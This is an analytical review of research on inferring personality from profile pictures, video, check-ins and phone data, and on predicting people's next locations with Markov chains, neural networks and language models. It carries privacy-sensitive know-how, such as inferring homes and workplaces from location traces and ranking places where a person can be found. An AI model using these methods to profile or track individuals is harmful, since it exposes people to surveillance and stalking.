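| Data | People | Source of trait scores | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter profile picture (Liu and colleagues) | 66,502 | Estimated from tweets | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
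| Twitter profile picture (Liu and colleagues) | 429 | Questionnaire | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Facebook profile picture (in Marengo and Montag) | about 100 | Questionnaire | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Instagram and Twitter, all data (Skowron and colleagues) | 62 | Questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Facebook, all data (Marengo and Montag) | 23 studies | Questionnaire | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

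(O = openness, C = conscientiousness, E = extraversion, A = agreeableness, N = neuroticism.)

The two questionnaire-based rows for profile pictures have average correlations of 0.12 and 0.15. A much larger 2017 study of Facebook profile pictures, with 11,736 users according to Samani and colleagues' list, reached 54% accuracy on self-assessed traits. That is equivalent to a similar correlation, about 0.13, if its two classes were the upper and lower halves of each scale. So a profile picture alone gives somewhat less than half the correlation that Facebook data as a whole gives. Larger collections of photos may do better, but the only held-out figure for them, from Cooper and colleagues, is even lower.

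So far, adding pictures to text has not detectably improved predictions of personality. Settanni, Azucar and Marengo (2018), in *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media*, compared studies that included pictures with studies that did not, and found no significant difference in accuracy. In Skowron and colleagues' data, adding image features to the text from both platforms reduced the error for agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism and increased it slightly for openness and extraversion. With 62 people, some of those changes are surely noise. These analyses predate today's image models, so they are better evidence about colour histograms and face counts than about what a current vision-language model could extract from the same photos.

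Marengo and Montag found an overall average correlation of 0.34, compared with about 0.75 between two short Big Five questionnaires filled in by the same person. They conclude that the predictions are not accurate enough for assessing individuals but may be useful for groups. For example, an advertiser can use them to reach an audience somewhat more extraverted than average, but an employer who uses them to screen a single applicant will often be wrong.

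The most recent of these reviews, *Digital data and personality* (2024), put the average for computer predictions at 0.30, over 42 studies. It also pooled 30 samples of people judging other people, where agreement with self-reports ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. The judges and the software used different material, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the higher figures for people seem at odds with a well-known 2015 finding by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell that a computer judged personality more accurately than friends and relatives did, although their computer used the Facebook pages that people had liked, not pictures.

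### What multimodal models recover

Researchers now mostly test large models that take in video, sound and text together. Kang and colleagues tested 27 of them on 1,104 fifteen-second clips of people talking to a camera. The models assigned each speaker one of five levels on each trait. The correct answers were the levels crowd workers had chosen after watching the clips, so the test covers only apparent personality.

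Gemini 3 Flash did best, choosing the right level 64% of the time. Random guessing would score 20%, which is a low baseline because always choosing the most common level would score at least that and probably much higher. GPT-4o scored 53% and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 56%, only a slight improvement.

The models also answered multiple-choice questions about the behaviour in each clip, such as when an expression changed or which gesture the speaker made. GPT-4o got 32% right and GPT-5.5 got 66%. GPT-4o-mini got only 17.5%, about chance level for six options, yet its trait ratings were right 48% of the time, so a model can evidently match the crowd's impression of a person while missing most of what the person does.

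Kang and colleagues call this prejudice. They report that 51% of correct ratings lacked support, meaning that a model rated at least three of the five traits correctly for a clip but failed more than half of the questions about behaviour. The label seems too strong to me for every such case, since some of the questions are hard for reasons that have little to do with judging character. The models did worst when asked what was happening inside a small box marked on the frame, averaging 31% correct. A human viewer who rightly found a speaker warm might also struggle to say at which second she raised an eyebrow. The difficulty of the questions is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o-mini's near-random score.

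The system described in *Traits Run Deep* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) won a competition to predict four personality traits from video interviews with 644 people. The traits came from HEXACO, an alternative to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility. A transcript of what the speakers said was more useful than features from their faces. Psychologists had written the interview questions to bring out particular traits, which may explain this result, but people in clips posted online are rarely answering such questions. The system also gave its language model each speaker's gender, age, education and work experience, so its predictions were not based on behaviour alone.

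None of this shows that a VLM can recover self-reported personality from someone's posts. Kang and colleagues scored the models against strangers' impressions, and Li and colleagues reported mean squared error, which cannot be converted to a correlation without knowing how widely the scores varied. The best available guide is still the comparison by Liao and colleagues, in which specialised video models did far better on apparent traits than on self-reported ones. Those models were not VLMs, but a VLM learns about character largely from what people write about each other, so I see no reason to expect it to predict self-reports better than impressions.

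Questionnaire answers may not be accurate, since people flatter themselves and a stranger may notice things that they would deny. Cooper and colleagues had four trained raters judge 400 of the students' Instagram photos, then compared the ratings with the students' own accounts of the same pictures. The raters and students agreed moderately on whether a situation was romantic (r = 0.53) and less on whether it was sociable (0.33) or pleasant (0.21). On how the person was behaving and feeling, the average correlation was −0.03. So even if the raters were right and the students wrong, the two groups were describing different things, and software trained on one group's ratings would be a bad substitute for the other's.

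### Faces, stereotypes and choices

Critics object that software that infers personality from faces mostly repeats what people already assume about faces. The objection is strongest where strangers supplied the trait scores. Liu and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Al Moubayed and colleagues in which 11 judges rated the personalities of the people in 829 portraits from a face-recognition database. A program that used only patterns of light and shade in the faces could then predict, with about 70% accuracy, whether a person's rating was above or below the median. This accuracy measures how well the program predicted the judges' impressions, since the people in the portraits were not asked about their own personalities. They had not chosen the portraits to represent themselves either.

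Scores from questionnaires or tweets avoid this problem, because neither depends on anyone looking at the face. But a model that predicts those scores from pictures can still use demographic information in the face. Liu and colleagues' inputs included the pictured person's apparent race. In their large sample, a face that the software classified as Black was associated with slightly lower neuroticism (r = −0.10) and slightly higher extraversion (r = 0.09), as estimated from tweets. A regression with those inputs can give two people different scores because of their apparent race, even if their pictures are otherwise identical. The average differences between groups may not be real either, since they could arise from how the text model handles the way different groups write.

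Defenders of the method reply that a posted picture is a piece of behaviour, because the user chose whether to show a face or a landscape, to appear alone or with friends, and to smile. Liu and colleagues cite 2010 work by Back and colleagues, who found that Facebook profiles reflect people's actual personality more than an idealised version of it. The large Twitter sample also offers some support. The five image-type features, which record little more than whether a picture contains faces and how many, reached correlations of 0.08 to 0.12 by themselves. This is more than half of what all 85 features achieved, and it doesn't require analysing anyone's facial features or expression.

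I find the reply convincing in principle, but the evidence for it is thin. In the questionnaire sample, those five features did not significantly predict any trait. Cooper and colleagues' themes, which are almost purely about content, scored 0.06 on new people. What people choose to post probably contains some valid signal, but nobody has shown with questionnaires that it is large.

The two kinds of evidence are hard to separate. For example, users whose tweets suggested extraversion were less likely to wear reading glasses in their pictures (r = −0.10), but they may have chosen to take their glasses off for the photo or may not have needed them. A fairer test than any of these would run the software on the same pictures twice, once with the faces masked and once with everything else masked, and score both sets of results against questionnaires. If the software kept most of its accuracy without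 faces, developers could leave them out, which would answer much of the objection.

### Other platforms and other countries

A model that works on one platform may fail on another, because people use each platform differently. Samani and colleagues compared Flickr and Twitter directly, using 334 people with accounts on both. Flickr pictures were better for predicting openness and conscientiousness, Twitter pictures were better for extraversion, and the two were about equal for the other traits. Pictures that users liked were more predictive on Twitter for every trait except openness. Combining the platforms slightly improved predictions for all traits except extraversion. But the models were trained separately for each platform, so the results don't show how much accuracy a model trained on one would lose on the other.

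The text model that supplied the labels was less accurate on Twitter than on Facebook, where its developers trained it. Its scores correlated with questionnaire results at about 0.35 on average on Facebook, but at only 0.19 for Liu and colleagues' Twitter users. The small sample may explain part of the difference, but a drop of nearly half is a reason to be cautious about buying a personality model and applying it to whatever posts are available.

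Reliance on a few datasets makes this worse. Of the 23 Facebook studies that Marengo and Montag pooled, 17 used myPersonality, a single collection of questionnaires and profiles. Because studies reuse this collection and the data from the 300 Flickr users, many results that appear independent come from the same people.

The evidence on culture is weaker still. Settanni and colleagues could not test for cultural differences because nearly all of their studies used English-speaking samples, and Marengo and Montag had the same problem. Kang and colleagues' clips are also in English. There are picture studies from the Chinese platform Weibo, including one of 3,162 users who assessed their own traits, but comparing countries would require using the same features and questionnaire in each.

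Liu and colleagues explain the link between conscientiousness and smiling portraits by suggesting that conscientious people post the kind of picture others expect. If that is right, the link depends on local convention. Where people expect a serious expression, or a picture of a child or a landscape, a conscientious user would post that instead, and a model trained on American Twitter accounts would score that user lower on conscientiousness.

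## Reading personality from the places people visit

Check-ins have so far correlated with personality no better than profile pictures have, although they should be a good guide because going somewhere takes more time and money than choosing a picture. The main study of check-ins found correlations of 0.15 to 0.23 with questionnaire scores, but did not test whether they hold for new people. Studies of phone data have run that test and found somewhat stronger links, but phones record far more than check-ins do, and most of the accuracy seems to come from calls and app use rather than location.

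### The Foursquare study

In *Personality and location-based social networks*, Chorley, Whitaker and Allen (2015) compared people's check-ins on Foursquare, then the most popular app dedicated to check-ins, with their answers to the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Volunteers logged in to a web page with their Foursquare accounts and filled in the questionnaire. In return, they could compare their scores with the average for other participants who had checked in at the same places. Over four months, 218 people opened the page and 183 finished the questionnaire. Nine of the 183 had never checked in anywhere, which left 174 people with 487,396 check-ins at 119,746 venues.

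Foursquare supplied a list of each person's venues and the number of check-ins at each, but no times. The researchers counted each person's check-ins and distinct venues, and calculated how popular those venues were with other Foursquare users and the average distance between all pairs of them. To measure sociability, they paid online workers to choose which venue categories were sociable. The workers chose 72% of the categories, and most of the sociable venues in the data were places to eat, so a check-in by someone eating alone could count as sociable.

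For variety, the researchers borrowed the Shannon diversity index from ecology, where it measures the mix of species in a habitat. Here the "species" were Foursquare's 663 categories of venue. If pᵢ is the share of a person's check-ins that fall in category i, the index is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If Ana divides her check-ins equally among cafés, gyms, cinemas and parks, each share is 0.25 and H = ln 4 = 1.39. Ben makes 70% of his check-ins at cafés and 10% at each of the other three, so H = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally used categories that would produce the same score, which is 4 for Ana and about 2.6 for Ben. The average for check-ins in the study was 3.58, equivalent to 36 categories. The index depends only on the shares, so Ana's score would not change if she swapped every gym for a clinic.

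### What the researchers expected and found

Chorley and colleagues started with five hypotheses, and the data supported none of them:

- Open people would check in at a wider variety of places. There was no significant correlation.
- Conscientious people would check in less, as other researchers had found for social use of Twitter. They checked in more.
- Extraverts would check in more at sociable venues. There was no significant correlation.
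- Agreeable people would check in less at popular venues, because they might put up with unpopular ones. There was no significant correlation.
- Neurotic people would check in less, because others could watch what they did. There was no significant correlation with the number of check-ins, although they did visit fewer venues.

The significant correlations mostly involved other pairings of traits and measures.

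| Trait | Check-in measure | r |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Number of sociable venues | 0.23 |
| Conscientiousness | Number of venues | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness | Number of check-ins | 0.17 |
| Conscientiousness | Variety of venues | 0.15 |
| Conscientiousness | Check-ins at sociable venues | 0.15 |
| Neuroticism | Number of venues | −0.17 |
| Neuroticism | Number of sociable venues | −0.16 |
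| Openness | Average distance between venues | 0.16 |
| Openness | Likes received by the venues | 0.15 |
| Openness | Share of check-ins at sociable venues | 0.15 |

The most conscientious third of users had checked in at 833 venues on average, and the least conscientious third at 580. But the numbers varied widely within each third. With a correlation of 0.21, the more conscientious of two randomly chosen users would have checked in at more venues only about 57% of the time.

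Chorley and colleagues suggest that conscientious people are more disciplined about recording their visits, so they may check in at more places without having gone to more. If two people each go to ten new places in a month, and one checks in at eight while the other remembers to at only five, the first will seem to have visited more. Conscientiousness also correlated positively with the number of venues in all nine of Foursquare's broad categories, including nightlife (0.22), which fits this explanation. If conscientious people had different tastes, they would presumably visit more of some kinds of place and fewer of others.

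Chorley and colleagues interpret the openness result as a sign that open people travel further for new experiences, but the measure mostly reflects long trips. The average distance between a user's venues was about 1,200 km, far more than most people cover in a normal week. If someone visits 10 of their 100 venues on a single holiday 5,000 km away, 900 of the 4,950 pairs of venues span that distance, which is enough to bring the average above 900 km. Income or a job that involves flying could therefore produce the same pattern.

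The researchers were surprised to find no result for extraversion. One possible reason is the sociability measure, which counts so many restaurants. Another is the sample size, since with 174 people a true correlation of 0.1 would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.

### Chance findings and unusual volunteers

The study had about 900 variables, because the researchers could count venues and check-ins separately for each category. Testing all of them against five traits would mean 4,500 correlations. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 225 of these would be significant by chance even if personality had no connection with check-ins. Since many variables overlap, chance findings would tend to cluster and look like a consistent pattern.

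The paper does not report all 4,500 tests. Its text concentrates on about a dozen measures, which give roughly 60 correlations, and about three of those would be significant by chance. It reports ten significant correlations, which is some evidence of a real link, but weaker evidence than it seems because the five results for conscientiousness are nearly one result counted five times.

A common safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 60 tests the threshold becomes about 0.0008, and for 4,500 about 0.00001. The correlation between conscientiousness and the number of venues has a p-value of about 0.004, which is above both thresholds. The openness results, with p-values of about 0.03 to 0.05, are much further above them. The Bonferroni correction is strict when the measures overlap this much, but Chorley and colleagues applied no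 correction at all.

Only the correlation between conscientiousness and sociable venues passes the milder threshold, with a reported p-value of 0.0007. But the p-values in the sociability analysis match a sample of about 209 people, and only 183 had finished the questionnaire. With 174 people, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.002 and would miss the threshold too.

The paper's main table of correlations also contradicts its text. In the table, neuroticism rises with the number of venues (0.18) and openness falls with distance (−0.16), the reverse of what the text reports. Extraversion also correlates clearly with the number of venues in the table (0.28). The text is probably right about neuroticism and extraversion, because its figures match the breakdown by type of place. Nothing else in the paper shows which sign is correct for openness and distance.

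The volunteers were not typical users either. They had made an average of 2,801 check-ins each. Foursquare launched in 2009 and the study ended in January 2014, so they must have averaged at least 1.5 check-ins a day. In a set of San Francisco check-ins described in *Mobile Homophily and Social Location Prediction* (2015), the average was 0.12 a day. People who check in that often and are willing to take a personality test to see a chart of the results may differ from other users in the traits being studied.

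The researchers also did not collect age, gender or country, so they could not adjust for them. Women report more neuroticism than men on average, for example, so if men and women used Foursquare differently, this could produce a correlation between neuroticism and the number of venues.

Most importantly, Chorley and colleagues did not try to predict the personality of anyone outside their sample, so the paper doesn't show whether its Foursquare correlations would hold for new people. The correlations in Cooper and colleagues' Instagram study shrank to almost nothing when tested on new people.

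### What phones record without a check-in

A phone can log calls, texts, app use, movement and location all day without its owner choosing to post anything. In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (2020), Stachl, Au and colleagues collected 30 days of such data from 624 volunteers. They trained models to predict scores on a personality questionnaire and tested them on people held back from training. The median correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.37 for extraversion, 0.31 for conscientiousness, 0.29 for openness and 0.05 for agreeableness. The models could not reliably predict overall emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism).

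Mobility was one of six types of behaviour in that study. Communication contributed most to accuracy overall, followed by app use. Check-ins would not reveal many of the useful clues. People who scored high on conscientiousness tended to start and finish using their phones earlier in the day, and a fuller battery when people unplugged their phones helped to predict love of order.

In *Phone-based Metric as a Predictor for Basic Personality Traits*, Mønsted, Mollgaard and Mathiesen (2016) studied 730 first-year students at the Technical University of Denmark, who received phones with logging software. The researchers analysed data from 636 of them and tried to predict whether each student fell in the low, middle or high third on each trait. For extraversion, their predictions were right 37% more often than a baseline guess, or for about 46% of students if the baseline is right a third of the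 time. The gain was between 5% and 9% for openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the predictions for conscientiousness were slightly worse than the baseline.

The researchers had calculated how far each student travelled, how long the student spent at home and how evenly the student's time was spread across different places. None of these measures made it into the final models, which kept only the features most closely correlated with each trait. Students at one university may have similar routines, so location could be more informative in a mixed population. The same method gave an average gain of 31% on an older set of 38 people, compared with 11% on the 636 students, which suggests how much a small sample can exaggerate a method's performance.

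*Modeling Personality vs. Modeling Personalidad* (Khwaja, Vaid and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest evidence for using location to infer personality. The researchers collected three weeks of phone data in the UK, Spain, Colombia, Peru and Chile, then trained models on four countries and tested them on the fifth. The models placed people in the correct half of each trait scale 63% to 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Location data were the best predictor of agreeableness and neuroticism, and time at home on weekend days and at work on weekdays were among the most useful details.

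These accuracies are suspiciously high. If trait scores and predictions are both bell-shaped, 63% to 72% corresponds to correlations of about 0.40 to 0.64. The lowest is for agreeableness, which Stachl and colleagues could not predict with almost four times as many people. Of the 545 people who finished the five-country study, Khwaja and colleagues analysed only the 166 with fairly complete data, and they chose the cut-off for missing data partly by checking how it affected accuracy. With 284 features for 166 people, a model can easily fit quirks of the sample. Accuracy was higher still in smaller subgroups, reaching 87% for agreeableness among the 54 women when the training data included their own countries. The researchers attribute this to differences between men and women, but overfitting would also produce it.

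Movement data without named places does not look more promising. Sze, Herrero and Garriga (2024), in *Personality Trait Inference via Mobile Phone Sensors*, used records of walking, cycling, driving, distance and stairs from 144 students at the London School of Economics. They scored their models with F1, which combines precision and recall. The better of two models scored 0.78 at placing students in the upper or lower half on extraversion, but only 0.39 at placing them in thirds, where random guessing would score about 0.33. A model that can tell the halves apart that well should do much better on thirds, so the 0.78 is probably due largely to luck.

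*Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, Elhai and Montag, 2023) combined 21 studies and found more modest results, with an average correlation of 0.35 for extraversion and 0.23 to 0.25 for the other traits. Even these figures are probably too high, because the researchers took the strongest result from each study, and small studies tended to report larger effects. Call and text logs improved the prediction of extraversion. Sensor data did not significantly improve prediction of any trait, but this category combined GPS with Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and battery records, so the contribution of location alone is unknown.

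Larger samples have not made psychological traits easy to predict. Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, recruited 7,633 people who closely matched the US population and gave access to a month of web browsing or phone use. Their models predicted demographics such as age and gender well, but moral attitudes and personal values poorly. The study did not cover the Big Five or use location traces, but its results suggest that people's records may reveal their demographics more readily than their psychological traits.

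Newer work is moving beyond the Big Five. *Personality Constructs Predictions Beyond FFM/Big5* (2026) extends phone-based prediction to 59 traits and types, which makes chance findings more likely. *Everyday Smartphone Behaviors Predict Life Outcomes* uses the phone behaviour of 752 Germans to predict 42 life outcomes without estimating personality first, and reports that phone behaviour outperformed questionnaire scores for at least some of them. If phone data predict an outcome directly, an insurer or lender would have little reason to estimate someone's conscientiousness first.

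### Chosen check-ins and automatic traces

A check-in names the venue, whereas a GPS trace contains only coordinates. Mønsted and colleagues allow for errors of up to 100 m, enough to confuse a café with the clinic next door. A check-in also shows that the user wanted to record the visit or let others know about it. Two people may go to the same gym and burger bar every week, but one checks in only at the gym and the other only at the burger bar. Their GPS traces would match, but their check-ins would indicate a difference in how they want to appear.

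Self-presentation could hide a trait as well as reveal it. Chorley and colleagues suggest that introverts may check in selectively at lively places to seem more outgoing, which would weaken any correlation between extraversion and sociable venues. They also cite Wang and Stefanone's 2013 study of Facebook check-ins, in which extraversion was related to showing off but not directly to how often people checked in. *Towards Psychometrics-based Friend Recommendations in Social Networking Services* (2017) accepts that a social media profile is a kind of performance, but argues from Facebook studies, none of which tested check-ins, that this need not distort the personality it expresses.

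Some check-ins are personal records rather than posts for an audience. *Who Benefits from the "Sharing" Economy of Airbnb?* (2016) cites research by Lindqvist and colleagues, who found that people use Foursquare to look back at where they have been. Chorley and colleagues' volunteers had even checked in at residences an average of 243 times each. Check-ins kept as a personal record may reflect someone's real routine more closely than check-ins meant to impress others, though they still depend on the user remembering to make them.

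A GPS trace covers what people forget or prefer not to post. It shows how long a visit lasted, which nights someone spent away from home, and whether they go to work at the same time each day. It can also separate visiting a place from recording the visit. *Big Five personality traits predict daily spatial behavior* used the phone records of 243 college students and found that extraverts went to more different places. The Foursquare study did not find this link, but the two samples differ in too many ways to tell whether the recording method explains the difference. A better test would collect check-ins and GPS traces from the same people. If conscientious people checked in at more venues but their phones showed no more visits, the Foursquare result would reflect record-keeping.

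The two kinds of data also differ in who can get them. A stranger can read a check-in if the audience setting allows it, but getting a GPS trace requires access to the phone or to data that an app or network has collected. The better-supported personality estimates are therefore mostly available to companies that already hold phone data, while someone who can see only the check-ins has little more to go on than the Foursquare correlations.

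## Predicting where a person will go next

Next-place prediction uses a person's earlier visits to estimate where they will go next. It works mainly because people keep returning to the same places. With a dense phone record, simple methods can correctly predict where someone will be in the next hour about three times in four, often because the person has not moved. With check-ins alone, the best current systems rank the correct place first for 27% to 41% of visits, depending on the dataset, and most of these correct predictions are probably for return visits.

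### Home, work and routine

Software can often find a person's home and workplace from timestamped locations, even if the person has never labelled either. It groups nearby coordinates into places and counts the records at each place by hour and day. The place with the most records late at night is probably home, and the one with the most records during weekday working hours is probably work.

Predicting where a person will go next is easier because people spend most of their time in a few places. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, studied three months of phone records from 45,000 people, who spent about 60% of their time at their two most visited places, typically home and work. The researchers also worked out each person's usual place for each hour of the week. People were at their usual place about 70% of the time, with a peak of 90% at night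 and dips at lunchtime and between 6 and 7 p.m. Weekends were about as regular as weekdays, so work schedules cannot be the only cause of this regularity. The researchers tested the usual places on the same records they had used to identify them, so a real forecast would probably be a little less accurate.

People also have different kinds of day. In *Patterns, Entropy, and Predictability of Human Mobility and Life*, Qin, Verkasalo and colleagues (2012) sorted the days of 58 smartphone users into types, such as working days and days at home. One user, nicknamed Jane Regular, had three types of day, while another, Joe Random, had 16. Guesses based on a person's habits at a given time of day were right 36% of the time, or 53% when the researchers also took the type of day into account. A live forecast would gain less, because they worked out the types from complete days. Slightly more than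 half of the users had working days regular enough to model, and their chance of leaving early rose as the day approached its usual length.

Posts record a person's movements less completely than phone data does. Someone may upload a photo hours after taking it. Many people never check in at home, and a nurse who posts during night shifts may appear to live at the hospital.

Companies with more data can infer these places on a large scale. *Cognitive-Aligned Spatio-Temporal Large Language Models For Next Point-of-Interest Prediction* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes CoAST, a system built for the Chinese navigation app Amap that treats home and workplace as fields in a user's profile. Few users had labelled theirs, so the team used a language model to label some from their movement histories, then trained another model on those labels to fill in the fields for everyone else. The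 paper doesn't report how often the inferred homes were right. Such errors matter because a home and a workplace together can also single someone out in data without names.

### Frequent places and Markov chains

The simplest method always predicts the place the person visits most often. Suppose Ana's history contains 66 moves between four places. The table shows how many times she went from the place in each row to the place in each column.

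| From | To home | To office | To café | To gym | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | – | 12 | 6 | 4 | 22 |
| Office | 6 | – | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Café | 2 | 8 | – | 0 | 10 |
| Gym | 14 | 0 | 0 | – | 14 |

Home is her most frequent destination, so always predicting home would be right for 22 of the 66 moves. Predicting the office when she is at home, and home otherwise, would be right for 34.

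A Markov chain predicts the next place from the current one. When Ana is at the office, it gives the gym a probability of 10/20, or 50%, home 30% and the café 20%. Choosing the largest number in each row of the table correctly predicts 12 + 10 + 8 + 14 = 44 moves, or two thirds. The chain would do somewhat worse on new moves, because the table already includes the moves it is tested on here.

The chain can also predict more than one move ahead. Multiplying the probabilities along each route and adding the results gives the chance that Ana will be at home two moves after the office. The route through the gym contributes 0.5 × 1 and the route through the café 0.2 × 0.2, for a total of 54%. A move with a very low probability in the table can also be a starting point for flagging unusual behaviour.

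In Qin and colleagues' phone data, a table of hourly transitions between places predicted a person's location correctly 74% of the time, about twice as often as guesses based on the time of day. Adding the type of day raised this only to 78%, so the transitions already captured most of the routine. Accuracy fell slowly for predictions further ahead, and the method was still better than the time-of-day guess several hours ahead. These figures include hours in which the person did not move.

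A basic Markov chain ignores everything except the current place. If Ana were at home on a Saturday morning, it would still give her a 55% chance of going to the office next. A designer can make separate tables for weekdays and weekends, or use the last two places instead of one, but either change leaves less data for each row. With 50 places, a table based on the last two could need 2,500 rows, most of them nearly empty. The chain also gives zero probability to any move the person has never made.

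### Neural networks and language models

Neural sequence models can use more of the history without needing a row for every combination. They turn each place, category and time into a list of numbers, and training gives similar lists to places that people use in similar ways. A recurrent network reads the visits in order and updates another list that summarises the sequence so far. Attention-based models compare the current situation with each earlier visit and give more weight to the relevant ones, so a visit last Friday evening can count for more than one this morning.

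Some of these models also learn from other users' routes. If many people walk from a particular station to a particular café, the model can suggest that café to someone who has used the station but never made that walk. This partly solves the problem of the zeros in Ana's table.

Large language models can predict a person's next place from a visit history written as text, without any training on check-ins. In *A Comparative Study of Demonstration Selection*, Nishida, Kawarada and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o up to 30 sequences of past visits, with a time, weekday, place number and category for each visit. They also gave it the user's latest visits and the time of the next one, and asked it to predict the place.

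With the best method of choosing past sequences, GPT-4o was right 35.9% of the time in New York, 30.5% in Tokyo and 21.1% in California and Nevada. LLM4POI, a language model trained on check-ins, scored 33.7%, 30.4% and 20.7%. The researchers picked the best method after seeing the test results, which slightly inflates GPT-4o's scores. Still, someone with a list of check-ins and access to a general model can apparently match a specialised system that is only a few years old. The data contained no place names, so GPT-4o had to rely on the pattern of visits rather than anything it had learned about particular venues.

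Newer systems combine a language model with other components, because the model can make better use of a category such as "gym" than of an arbitrary place number. *Category-Anchored Large Language Models for Next POI Recommendation* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes ANCHOR, a system in which a language model predicts the category of the next visit. ANCHOR then assembles up to 2,000 candidate places from the likely categories, the person's history and their preferences, and a smaller network ranks them. Without the language model's contribution, accuracy in New York fell from 41.4% to 38.6%, so most of the accuracy comes from the other parts.

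### How predictable people can be

Entropy measures how uncertain a person's next location is, given their past movements. It is the same kind of quantity as the diversity index that Chorley and colleagues applied to venue categories, but here it also reflects the order of visits and is measured in bits. If someone is equally likely to go to either of two places, the entropy is 1 bit, and with eight equally likely places it is 3 bits.

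Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on accuracy. Let Π be the probability that the best possible prediction is right, and N the number of places the person visits. Part of the uncertainty is whether the prediction is right, which amounts to

H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π).

The rest is where the person goes when the prediction is wrong. This is greatest when the other N − 1 places are equally likely, and it applies only in the fraction 1 − Π of cases. The person's entropy S cannot exceed the sum of the two parts, so the highest possible accuracy is the solution of

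S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

A computer can find Π by trying different values. For N = 50 and S = 0.8 bits, Π is about 0.93, and the two parts are roughly 0.38 and 0.42. For S = 3 bits, Π falls to about 0.63.

Song and colleagues applied this formula to their phone records. The typical user had an entropy of 0.8 bits, equivalent to a choice between 1.7 equally likely places, which gave a ceiling of 93%. No user had a ceiling below 80%, and people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were about as predictable as those who stayed local. When the researchers ignored the order of visits and used only how often each person visited each place, the typical ceiling fell to about 30%.

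The 93% is an upper limit on accuracy, though people often quote it as if software had achieved it. The closest the paper came to a prediction was the 70% figure, the share of the time that people were at their usual place for that hour. Each place was an area of about 3 km² around a phone tower, so even a correct prediction would not identify a building. A typical user's location was unknown for about 70% of hours, because the phone company recorded it only when the person used the phone. The researchers had to extrapolate the entropy that complete records would have shown, a method they checked on 100 users with hourly data.

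*Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed later attempts to calculate the ceiling. Much of the 93% comes from predicting where someone will be in the next hour, when they often haven't moved. If Ana is at the office at 10 a.m., "office" is a good answer for 11 a.m., but it predicts no movement. When other researchers calculated the ceiling for predicting the next different place, it dropped to about 71% in one analysis and 65% in another. The 93% figure is therefore much too high for predicting where someone will go next.

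The calculated limit on prediction accuracy may be too low for the original hourly question. Researchers estimate entropy by measuring how much a sequence of places can be compressed, since repetitive sequences compress more. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that this method misses links between visits that are far apart, so some regular behaviour looks random, which makes the entropy estimate too high and the limit too low. In their tests, recurrent networks, which can use some of those links, exceeded the calculated limit.

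An earlier study had the same problem. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues calculated a predictability limit of 88% for 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire, but their Markov models reached 87% on one class of trajectories and 95% on another. A true limit cannot be exceeded, so something in the calculation must have been wrong.

The ceiling also applies only to predictions made from past locations alone. A caption such as "see everyone at the match on Saturday" could make a normally unpredictable evening easy to predict.

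### From phone records to check-ins

Song and colleagues' phone records had gaps but still covered about seven hours of a typical user's day. Check-ins are far sparser. The standard New York test set contains 104,074 Foursquare check-ins by 1,075 people over about ten and a half months, or one per person about every three days. In the California and Nevada set, from the defunct service Gowalla, people checked in about once every ten days on average.

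Because check-ins have so many gaps, the next check-in may not be the next place the person visits. Ana may go from the office to a supermarket, then home, then to a bar, and check in only at the office and the bar. A model trained on her check-ins would learn to predict a move from the office to the bar, and that prediction would count as correct. Such a model predicts only the visits that people will record.

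The trace also needs enough repetition. *Leveraging periodicity in human mobility for next place prediction* describes algorithms that use only the current time and location, and reports that their accuracy depended on the ratio of periodic movement to "noise", such as one-off visits.

The table gives the percentage of first guesses that were right (the hit rate at 1). The figures for GPT-4o come from Nishida and colleagues, those for CoAST from Zhai and colleagues, and the rest from Bai and colleagues.

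| System | New York | Tokyo | California and Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRME, a simple model of transitions and preferences | 11.6 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 13.1 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| GETNext, which adds other users' routes | 24.1 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o with a history as text | 35.9 | 30.5 | 21.1 |
| CoAST, a language model trained on movements | 40.3 | 33.1 | 27.2 |
| ANCHOR | 41.4 | 36.0 | 26.3 |

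When ANCHOR made ten guesses instead of one, they included the right place 75% of the time in New York, 67% in Tokyo and 49% in California and Nevada. Ten guesses might be enough for someone trying to find a person and willing to wait outside several places, though they would be of little use for planning a delivery.

New systems appear to beat old ones by a wide margin, but the simple baselines they are compared with may be weaker than they need to be. The main comparisons in these papers leave out the most basic rule, which is to always guess the user's most frequent place. *Think Before You Act* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does include FPMC, a Markov-type model that shares transition information between users. In Tokyo, FPMC's top five guesses included the right place 44% of the time, a better result than nine of the ten other existing systems tested, including several that use language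 models. The paper's own system, IntentPOI, scored 53%. The gap was wider in California and Nevada, where FPMC scored 25% and IntentPOI 41%.

Results for the same system also vary from paper to paper. GETNext's hit rate at 5 in Tokyo was 40% according to Bai and colleagues but 17% according to Liu, Liang and colleagues, although both used data with identical numbers of users, places and check-ins. The gap must come from differences in set-up or tuning. Because a system's score can vary by more than 20 points between papers, beating it by two or three points is weak evidence that a new system is better.

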